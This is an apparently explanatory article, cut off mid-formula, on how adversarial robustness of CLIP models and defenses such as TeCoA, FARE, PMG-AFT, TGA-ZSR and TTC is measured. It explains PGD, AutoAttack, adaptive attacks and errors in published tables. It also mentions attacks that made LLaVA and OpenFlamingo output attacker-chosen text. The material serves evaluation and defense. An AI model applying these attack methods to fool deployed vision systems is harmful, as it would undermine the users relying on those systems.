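# How adversarially robust CLIP models are tested, and where their robustness is overstated

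## What does it mean to say that a CLIP model is robust?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that matches images with text. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), after training it on 400 million image-text pairs. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in a shared space where an image and a fitting description lie close together. CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to recognize, because a user can describe each category in words. Developers also use its image encoder in chat models that accept pictures, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

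Like other neural image classifiers, CLIP can be fooled by adversarial images. Someone who knows the model makes one by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the model gives a wrong answer. Since 2022, researchers have published many CLIP variants and add-on defenses meant to resist such alterations, usually citing a percentage as evidence of robustness. That percentage means little unless the reader knows how they attacked the model and what they averaged.

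### How CLIP picks a label

Zero-shot classification means choosing the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding, with no training on the dataset in question. The user first writes one sentence per class by inserting the class name into a prompt template, such as "A photo of a {}". The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. This happens once, because the list of classes stays the same from image to image. When an image arrives, the image encoder produces a single embedding for it, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and each text embedding: the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The highest value wins. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and t_k for the sentence of class k,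 so that the predicted label of an image x is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \underset{k=1,\dots,K}{\arg\max}\; \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosines never leave the range from −1 to 1, which is too narrow for the usual conversion into probabilities (the softmax function) to yield confident answers. CLIP therefore divides them by a small number called the temperature. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes this as multiplication by 100:

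$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{100\,\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_j))}}$$

Suppose CLIP has to classify a photograph of a cat as a cat, dog or car, and the cosines for the three classes are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20. The scores are then 27, 25 and 20, and the probabilities are 88.0%, 11.9% and 0.1%, so CLIP answers "cat". The temperature affects how confident the answer looks but never the order of the classes.

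Now suppose a change to the pixels moves the image embedding slightly, so that the cosine for "cat" drops to 0.25 and the cosine for "dog" rises to 0.26, neither changing by more than 0.02. CLIP then classifies the image as "dog", with a probability of 73%.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. In tests of CLIP classifiers, the attacker usually wants any wrong label and has full access to the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues defend assuming full access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret.

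What the attacker can do comes down to one number, the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. An image z is adversarial for an image x with true label y if

$$\hat{y}(z) \neq y, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

and z is still a valid image. The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest single entry, so the budget limits each pixel value separately and places no limit on how many of them change. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels per color, and a budget of 1/255 amounts to one level up or down. That is very little for one pixel. But CLIP commonly takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, which gives the attacker 150,528 values to adjust together. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and changes of 4/255 as something a user might notice when looking closely.

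Most attacks use the gradient to find a harmful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes which small change to each pixel would raise the model's error, takes a step in that direction, brings the result back within the budget if it exceeds it, and repeats. PGD-10 takes ten steps.

Real attackers don't have to stay within any such budget, as Carlini and colleagues concede. They still defend the setup, rightly arguing that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, even though resisting tiny changes does not imply resisting those attacks.

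### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and why the second is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. The ideal form of robust accuracy is the share that it would still classify correctly under the worst change the budget allows. For n test images,

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(z) = y_i]$$

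where the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is the trouble. Even at 1/255, with three options per pixel value (down, same, up), the number of candidate images has more than 71,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, and for large networks an exact answer by cleverer means is usually out of reach as well.

Researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. When the attack succeeds, it produces an adversarial image that anyone can check, which proves that the model is not robust on that input. When it fails, an adversarial image may still exist that a different attack, or the same attack with different settings, would find. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its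 own figures that way. Adding a better attack to the test can lower the bound but cannot raise it.

Schlarmann and colleagues show how far off a bound can be. They attacked LLaVA, with the original CLIP as its image encoder, trying to make it output a sentence of the attacker's choosing at a budget of 2/255. The attack succeeded in 89 of 150 attempts with 500 steps, and in all 150 with 10,000 steps. A tester who stopped at 500 steps would have concluded that an undefended model resists about 40% of these attacks.

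When a model is tested with several attacks, Goodfellow (2018) argues in *New CleverHans Feature* for taking the worst case for each image and then averaging over the images. Reporting the highest error rate of any single attack instead can overstate robustness. If ten attacks each fool the model on a different tenth of the images, the highest single error rate is 10%, but the image-by-image error rate is 100% because every image is misclassified under some attack. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks from Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), takes the worst case for each image.

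By definition, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images. An unchanged image lies within any budget, so an attacker may always leave the image alone, and if the model already gets the clean image wrong, the attack succeeds. Every image that counts as robust must therefore also count as correct when clean. This limit, which we call the consistency rule, also holds for measured figures as long as the tester includes the unmodified image among the attack's candidates. If the tester leaves it out, measured robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy, because a perturbation occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

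### Two families of defense

Adversarial fine-tuning continues the training of CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. At each step, an attack such as PGD searches for the image change that most damages the current encoder's output, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The four methods that appear most often below leave the text encoder unchanged. They differ in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, and so in what they preserve of the original model.

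*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced TeCoA, the first of these methods. TeCoA trains on labeled photographs from ImageNet. Its loss pulls the embedding of an attacked image toward the text embedding of the correct class and away from those of the other classes, which preserves the match between images and class names.

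FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, also trains on ImageNet images, but it uses neither labels nor text. It penalizes the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original CLIP's embedding of the clean one, so it preserves the original embedding itself.

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which uses a loss like TeCoA's and adds two terms to preserve predictions. One keeps the model's class probabilities on an attacked image close to those the original CLIP gives for the same attacked image, and the other keeps them close to the model's own probabilities for the clean image. Wang and colleagues trained mainly on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small images in 200 classes.

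TGA-ZSR is designed to preserve attention, meaning the image regions that the model links to the text. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) says that one part of the method aligns attention on attacked images with attention on clean ones, and another protects performance on clean images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TGA-ZSR's developers also trained on TinyImageNet.

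Making CLIP more robust lowers its accuracy on clean images, which is known as the clean-robust tradeoff. Schlarmann and colleagues found that average clean accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 73.1% for undefended CLIP to 54.2% for the TeCoA model they trained at 4/255. They attribute the loss to TeCoA's use of a fixed list of ImageNet class names, because the training does nothing to preserve an image's position relative to any other text. Consistent with this explanation, TeCoA's embeddings of 500 clean ImageNet images lay at an average squared distance of 292.7 from the original ones, compared with 47.6 for FARE. FARE is trained to reduce almost exactly this distance, so the figures are better evidence about the mechanism than about which model is more useful.

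Test-time defenses leave CLIP's trained weights unchanged. When an image arrives, they modify the image, the prompt or the embedding to try to undo any attack. Fu and Zhang divide these defenses further into those that tune something for each image and those that only transform the input. Test-time defenses are appealing because nobody has to retrain a large model. But the system being tested is now CLIP plus the defense, so an attack computed against CLIP alone may be a poor guide to how vulnerable the combination is.

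### What stands behind a results table

A results table in this field typically has one row per model and one column per dataset, with clean and robust accuracy for each and an average at the end. The small excerpt below, from *Robust CLIP*, shows clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy at 4/255 after it, in percent. Both defended models were trained at 4/255.

| Model | STL-10 (objects) | Cars | EuroSAT (satellite images) | Average of 13 datasets |
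|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 99.3 / 0.0 | 77.9 / 0.0 | 62.6 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 93.4 / 74.3 | 37.9 / 8.4 | 22.5 / 6.6 | 54.2 / 31.9 |
| FARE | 96.0 / 74.4 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 18.3 / 11.1 | 61.1 / 32.4 |

Results vary widely across the datasets behind each average. TeCoA keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy on STL-10 but loses about half of it on cars. Each entry also depends on the choice of attack, budget, datasets, prompts and summary method, which the table does not show. Wang and colleagues made nearly all of these choices differently.

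| Choice | Schlarmann and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, main table |
|---|---|---|
| Size of CLIP | ViT-L/14 (larger) | ViT-B/32 (smaller) |
| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet | TinyImageNet |
| Attack | Two attacks from AutoAttack, 100 steps each | PGD-10 |
| Budget in the test | 2/255 and 4/255 | 1/255 |
| Prompts | Several templates, averaged | A template such as "This is a photo of a {}" |
| Summary figure | Mean of 13 datasets, without the training set | Mean of 16 datasets, with the training set |

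Both papers report an average robust accuracy for TeCoA, 31.9% in one and 26.96% in the other, but these figures measure different things. TeCoA is a training recipe, and the two models trained with it differ in size, training data and the attack used to test them.

The consistency rule is a quick first check on such tables. Wang and colleagues report that TeCoA classifies 37.89% of clean images correctly on PCAM, a two-class set of medical images, and 53.68% of attacked ones. For PMG-AFT, the figures are 48.24% and 57.64%. Neither pair is possible on the same images with a properly run attack. The clean figures were probably copied incorrectly, because in both rows the clean figure for PCAM is identical to the clean figure for cars in the next column. The printed averages support this explanation, since they are correct only if the clean PCAM figures were about 54.2% and 57.7%, which both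 satisfy the rule.

Reported accuracy can also be higher under attack than on clean images for a harmless reason. In *Robust CLIP*, the FARE model trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% on attacked ones. Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole dataset but attacked only 1,000 images, and a 0.2-point gap could easily arise by chance in a sample that small.

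Small differences matter more when the methods being compared have similar scores, as they often do. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) gives average robust accuracies under AutoAttack of 37.62% for TeCoA, 38.09% for PMG-AFT and 37.18% for FARE, over 15 datasets. One of the 15 is ImageNet, where TeCoA leads FARE by more than ten points. Without ImageNet, FARE has a higher average than TeCoA, 37.8% to 37.5%.

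## How much does a stronger attack lower the reported robustness?

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a published score depends partly on how hard the tester searched for adversarial images. Wang and colleagues attacked undefended CLIP on 16 datasets at a budget of 1/255. The model classified 17.38% of the images correctly on average under PGD-10, but the same model managed only 1.74% under AutoAttack. About nine tenths of the robustness measured with PGD-10 was therefore due to the weakness of that attack.

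### How PGD works and what it can miss

PGD starts from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats a single update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

L is the loss that the attack tries to raise, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class y. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each pixel value, and its sign shows whether increasing or decreasing that value would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, the step size η. The projection P then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid range.

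With a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, a pixel value that starts at brightness level 100 and whose gradient stays positive reaches 104 after four steps. The projection then cancels every further step upward.

An attack's strength depends on its step size as well as its number of steps. Ten steps of ε/100 move a pixel value by at most a tenth of the budget, so the attack never reaches the larger changes the budget allows. Steps can also be too large. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) tested its method, TGA-ZSR, with 100 steps, using 1/255 as both the budget and the step size. If such an attack starts from the clean image, its first step moves nearly every pixel value to the edge of the budget. From then on, each value can only be one brightness level down, unchanged or one level up. An image saved with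 256 brightness levels allows nothing finer anyway, but the search is less effective because every step changes the whole image by the full budget and can easily overshoot.

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps when the step size is fixed. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading guide to an attack's strength, so PGD-100 is not necessarily much stronger than PGD-10.

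The choice of loss can also make PGD miss adversarial images. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the right class from 90% to 30% and spreads the rest over a hundred wrong classes, none of which gets more than 5%. Cross-entropy has risen a lot, but the model still gives the right answer. A loss that compares the right class with the most probable wrong class would have pushed the attack toward a misclassification.

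APGD, which Croce and Hein designed to replace PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a 100-step run, it has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same.

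Croce and Hein compared PGD and APGD on 43 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial attacks. With cross-entropy, the most effective fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD left 54.00%. With their own DLR loss, PGD left 50.47% and APGD left 48.53%. Changing the loss lowered the average by four to five points, while APGD's automatic step sizes lowered it by one or two. A tester who adds steps to PGD but keeps cross-entropy may be fixing the less important problem.

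### Vanishing gradients and CLIP's temperature

Cross-entropy has a particular weakness when the model is very confident. Write z_i for the score of class i, which for CLIP is 100 times the cosine, and p_i for its probability. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient in this expression approaches 0.

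CLIP's temperature makes such confidence common. For example, if there are two classes and the right one has a cosine of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.20, multiplying by 100 gives scores of 30 and 20, and the right class gets a probability of about 0.99995. Both coefficients are then about 0.00005 in size. Without the multiplication, the probability would be 0.52 and the coefficients about 0.48.

A small gradient usually does PGD no harm, since a gradient of 0.00005 has the same sign as a gradient of 5. But if the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, its sign is also zero, and PGD leaves the pixel value unchanged. Half precision, a 16-bit number format that makes large models faster, has no positive numbers below about 0.00000006. If the difference between the two scores has a gradient of 0.0005 for some pixel value, multiplying that gradient by 0.00005 gives 0.000000025,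 which half precision rounds to zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a classifier by Atzmon and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They ran a 100-step PGD attack with cross-entropy after dividing the classifier's scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Like CLIP's temperature, this division doesn't change the order of the classes, so all four versions are equally robust. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the scores gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. A tester can do the same with CLIP by leaving out the factor of 100 when computing the attack.

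The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio, "logits" being another word for the scores) removes the dependence on scale altogether. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the loss is positive only when the model gets the image wrong. Dividing by the denominator cancels the scale of the scores. If the cosines are 0.30 for the right class and 0.25 and 0.20 for two others, the loss is −0.05/0.10 = −0.5. Multiplying the cosines by 100 gives scores of 30, 25 and 20, and the loss is still −5/10 = −0.5.

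A dataset with two classes has no third score, so the formula is undefined. Using the second score in its place wouldn't help, because the numerator and denominator would then be equal for every correctly classified image. The loss for those images would always be −1, and its gradient would be zero.

There is also a targeted version, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

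The targeted DLR loss averages the third- and fourth-highest class scores because, with the third alone, the loss would be constant whenever the target class is in third place. It therefore needs at least four classes. Running the targeted attack once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes takes longer than a single untargeted run, but it's usually more effective. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein got a lower robust accuracy with the targeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons, even though they gave the untargeted version five random restarts. For one classifier, robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. According to Schlarmann and colleagues, the original tests of TeCoA used the untargeted version.

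### What the four parts of AutoAttack add

AutoAttack consists of four attacks. APGD with cross-entropy runs once, for 100 steps, and APGD with the targeted DLR loss runs for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes. FAB also runs toward nine wrong classes, but it looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. Square makes random changes to square patches of the image, without using gradients, and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model. An image that withstands all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps plus the random search, compared with ten steps in PGD-10.

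The variety of attacks matters as much as the effort put into them, as the four classifiers below show. Croce and Hein tested all four on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to about 8/255. The classifier by Madry and colleagues uses ordinary adversarial training. Pang, Xiao and Chan, each with colleagues, developed the other three. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Developers' own figure |
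|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

For Madry's classifier, any of the three gradient-based attacks would have done almost as well as the full set. Pang's classifier looks extremely robust when tested only with the cross-entropy attack, but it has no robustness at all. On Xiao's classifier, FAB causes no errors beyond those the classifier already makes without an attack, while Square, which needs no gradients, is the most effective. Across all 49 classifiers in the study, targeted DLR was the most reliable attack in the set. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, whereas cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

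AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the developers had published for 48 of the 49 classifiers, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the developers had used PGD with 180 restarts. None of these classifiers is a CLIP model, so the sizes of the drops don't apply directly to CLIP. The study does show that competent researchers regularly overestimate the robustness of their own defenses when they choose the attack themselves. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

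### Large and small gaps on CLIP models

Wang and colleagues give results for PGD-10 and AutoAttack on the same models, both at a budget of 1/255. The results are percentages, averaged over their 16 datasets.

| Model | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 17.38 | 1.74 | 15.64 |
| TeCoA | 26.96 | 10.33 | 16.63 |
| PMG-AFT | 31.95 | 17.91 | 14.04 |

Under the stronger attack, TeCoA loses more than 60% of its reported robustness and PMG-AFT loses more than 40%. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, TeCoA falls from 19.21% to 0.21%. PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA still grows, from 4.99 to 7.58 points. The robustness that Wang and colleagues first report is therefore too high, but the new results support their claim that PMG-AFT is the better method.

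The row for undefended CLIP helps check the attack itself, because it's widely agreed that this model has almost no robustness. On PCAM, a two-class medical dataset, PGD-10 lowered the model's accuracy only from 53.40% to 51.61%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 0.16%. When an attack fails to break an undefended model on a dataset, a defended model's accuracy under that attack isn't evidence of robustness there.

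The cause of the weakness is less clear. The update rule that Wang and colleagues print adds the gradient without taking its sign. If their code does the same, the steps would be tiny whenever the gradient is small, which could explain the result on PCAM. But the formula may just be shorthand. Even their AutoAttack run seems to have missed some adversarial examples, since it left undefended CLIP with 13.47% accuracy on STL-10, a ten-class set of object photographs. Yu and colleagues got 0.03% with the same CLIP size, budget and attack.

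Schlarmann and colleagues found another large gap when they attacked the chat model OpenFlamingo on image captioning. An earlier attack by Schlarmann and Hein ran once per image in single precision, the usual 32-bit format. The newer attack first runs APGD in half precision against several correct captions, then uses single precision, which is more exact but takes more computation, only on the images that the first step did not break. With a FARE encoder and a budget of 2/255, the caption quality score was 67.9 under the old attack and 30.4 under the new one. The average running time also fell from more than five hours to 40 minutes, so a weak test is not always the result of limited computing power.

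A stronger attack sometimes lowers the reported robustness only slightly. *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026), the journal version of the TGA-ZSR paper, tests several fine-tuned models at 1/255. Switching from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered average robust accuracy from 28.06% to 26.55% for TeCoA, from 32.51% to 30.78% for PMG-AFT, and from 28.02% to 27.47% for LAAT, which fine-tunes CLIP with more widely separated text embeddings. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which works on the difference between class scores, gave averages in between: 27.16% for TeCoA, 31.07% for PMG-AFT and 27.95% for LAAT.

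A stronger attack lowers TeCoA's reported robustness by almost 17 points in one paper and by 1.5 in another. The two papers use separately trained TeCoA models. Whatever the reason for the difference, the size of the drop isn't a fixed property of the method.

A large gap between robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack proves that the PGD figure was too high. The defense can still help, as PMG-AFT does, with ten times the robust accuracy of undefended CLIP under AutoAttack. The gap could come from the number of steps, the step size, the loss or a model whose gradients are uninformative, and its size alone doesn't show which. A small gap is good evidence that PGD was reasonably well set up for that model. It is weaker evidence that the true robust accuracy is close to the reported one, because three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, as PGD does, and could fail on the same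 images.

### TGA-ZSR's missing AutoAttack score

Yu and colleagues (2024) report that TGA-ZSR's average robust accuracy falls from 42.09% under PGD-100 to 30.86% under AutoAttack, both at 1/255. Its lead over PMG-AFT shrinks from 9.58 points to 0.08. They list as a limitation that the improvement under AutoAttack "remains limited".

But the two figures belong to different models. TGA-ZSR's training loss is a sum of three terms:

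$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{AR}} + \beta L_{\text{AMC}}$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy on attacked images. The other two terms preserve the original CLIP's attention, L_AR on attacked images and L_AMC on clean ones. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.08 and β to 0.05 for the PGD and CW tests, then kept α the same but lowered β to 0.009 for the AutoAttack test. These weights affect training, so each setting produces a separate model. The 2024 paper gives no AutoAttack score for the model that achieved the headline figure of 42.09%.

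The 2026 version doesn't supply one either. Yu and colleagues (2026) again used different model weights for the AutoAttack test, both for TGA-ZSR and for its successor, Comp-TGA, but they added the clean accuracy of those models. The table gives their 2026 figures, in percent.

| Model | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 46.60 | 32.51 | 31.07 | 30.78 |
| TGA-ZSR, β = 0.05 | 56.44 | 42.09 | 41.24 | not reported |
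| TGA-ZSR, β = 0.009 | 50.42 | not reported | not reported | 30.77 |
| Comp-TGA, β = 0.10 | 55.44 | 44.46 | 44.42 | not reported |
| Comp-TGA, β = 0.07 | 48.94 | not reported | not reported | 31.41 |

Averaged over repeated runs, TGA-ZSR's AutoAttack score is now 0.01 points below PMG-AFT's. Comp-TGA leads PMG-AFT by 0.63 points under AutoAttack, compared with 11.95 under PGD. The models in the AutoAttack test are about six points less accurate on clean images than those in the headline results, although both still beat PMG-AFT there.

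Elsewhere in the 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues give TGA-ZSR an overall score of 42.64%, the average of 42.09, 41.24, 30.77 and 56.44. This average combines one model's AutoAttack result with another model's PGD, CW and clean results. No single model in either paper has that score.

The 2024 paper's tests of the weights α and β suggest that the two TGA-ZSR models differ greatly in robustness. With α at 0.08, the average under PGD-100 was 31.58% for β = 0.03, 37.28% for 0.04, 41.96% for 0.05 and 40.16% for 0.06. The 2026 paper adds a model with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, which scored 31.43%. The model tested with AutoAttack used β = 0.009, so it probably also scores around 31.5% under PGD. Its drop from PGD to AutoAttack would then be less than one point, and most of the apparent 11-point drop would come from switching models.

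The headline model's score under AutoAttack is therefore unknown. It could be higher than 30.86%, but then it's hard to see why Yu and colleagues would have changed the weights. Their explanation doesn't settle the matter, because the two papers report different best values of β on held-out TinyImageNet images: 0.05 in the 2024 paper, and 0.009 under PGD in the 2026 paper.

There is some evidence that the headline model, TGA-ZSR, is less robust than its PGD score suggests. When Yu and colleagues doubled the attack budget to 2/255, its average accuracy under PGD fell from 42.09% to 11.48%. PMG-AFT fell only from 32.51% to 19.64%, and TeCoA, which had started 14 points behind TGA-ZSR, finished ahead of it at 14.20%. All three had trained against attacks of 1/255. TGA-ZSR may have learned to resist the specific attack it trained on, a two-step PGD whose step size equals the budget, as it does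 in the PGD-100 test. In TGA-ZSR's favor, the 2026 paper reports 39.55% under an attack that also targets the attention maps, though Yu and colleagues warn that this attack may need refinement. Running all four parts of AutoAttack on TGA-ZSR would directly test whether its PGD score overstates its robustness.

### When "AutoAttack" means only part of AutoAttack

Schlarmann and colleagues state that they used only the two APGD parts of AutoAttack in their classification tests. Leaving out the other two parts probably matters little for models like theirs. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier that scored 27.7% under the targeted DLR part alone and 27.6% under all four parts. The difference can be much larger for other models, such as Xiao's classifier, which scored 32.34% under the stronger of the two APGD parts and 18.50% under the full set.

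The robust accuracies for PCAM are weaker evidence because they rest on a single attack. PCAM has two classes, which the DLR loss can't handle, so Schlarmann and colleagues ran only APGD with cross-entropy. That attack had the worst individual failure in Croce and Hein's study.

Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both say they used the standard version of AutoAttack, and both report results for PCAM, which has two classes. The standard version includes the targeted DLR loss, which needs at least four. Neither group explains what it ran on PCAM instead of that loss.

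The FARE results in the 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues are also doubtful, because the model scores highest under AutoAttack, supposedly the strongest test. It averages 18.25% under PGD-100, 19.52% under APGD and 19.78% under AutoAttack. On PCAM it gets 3.43% under APGD and 10.23% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes APGD and counts an image as robust only if every attack in it fails, so its score cannot be higher than APGD's when the model, images and settings are the same. Either the settings differed between the two tests, or the AutoAttack run on PCAM was incomplete.

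## Do test-time defenses survive attacks designed against them?

Researchers who test a fine-tuned CLIP model compute the attack on that model. For a test-time defense, they usually run a static attack, in which they compute the adversarial images on undefended CLIP and then test CLIP with the defense on those images. In an adaptive attack, the tester uses knowledge of the defense to look for images that fool CLIP even with the defense in place.

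In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their own defense against static and adaptive attacks on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, at a budget of 4/255. The defended model classified 99.4% of the images correctly under the static attack but only 1.29% under the adaptive one.

### What the attacker knows

Here f is undefended CLIP and g is the defended system, whose answer may also depend on random draws r, such as noise or crops. The attacker looks for a change δ within the budget that raises a loss L, and the choice of L depends on what the attacker knows.

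| The attacker knows | The attack maximizes |
|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP only | $L(f(x+\delta), y)$ |
| The defense, but not its random draws | The average of $L(g(x+\delta, r), y)$ over possible draws $r$ |
| The defense and its random draws | $L(g(x+\delta, r), y)$ for the actual draw $r$ |

A static attack doesn't use g, so its results apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defense or ignores it.

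Developers of test-time defenses are mostly open about assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defense. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with "full access to the vanilla CLIP model, but no knowledge of the defense mechanism". They took this assumption from *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which justifies it by arguing that attackers "rely on open-source models and have no idea about the victim model's algorithm". *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) likewise gives the attacker CLIP's weights and gradients but no knowledge of what the user does at test time.

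Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues apply to robustness tests, the attacker knows the defense but not its random draws. The method is public, but fresh random numbers can stay secret, like a cryptographic key. Some defenses use no randomness, so an attacker who knows the method knows the whole defense.

Randomness also protects less when the attacker can try again. Suppose a defended system classifies a given attacked image correctly 80% of the time, with its randomness drawn independently at each attempt. It then has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of classifying that image correctly in all of ten attempts.

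### How the defenses work

TTC (test-time counterattacks), the method of Xing and colleagues, starts by adding random noise n to the image and measuring how far the embedding moves, relative to its length:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x+n) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

Small random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the attack having already pushed the image in the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, since random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and leaves it with just the noise added. Otherwise, it searches for a change of up to 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from its starting point. This "counterattack" needs no label, but it also isn't directed toward the correct class.

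Much of TTC's robustness depends on the threshold of its noise test. Against PGD-10 at 1/255, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 cut average robust accuracy from 39.17% to 4.56%, because most attacked images then passed as clean. Raising it to 0.4 increased robust accuracy to 44.52% but reduced clean accuracy from 59.75% to 47.75%. Xing and colleagues also used two counterattack steps against attacks of 1/255 and five against attacks of 4/255. They acknowledge as a limitation that a real defender wouldn't know the attacker's budget.

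R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) makes 64 views of each image by random augmentation and keeps those that CLIP classifies most confidently. It then adjusts the prompt, in a single optimization step, to make CLIP more confident still. An older method, TPT, instead minimized the entropy H of the average prediction, where low entropy means high confidence. Sheng and colleagues split that quantity into two parts:

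$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\left(H(p^b) + \mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar{p})\right)$$

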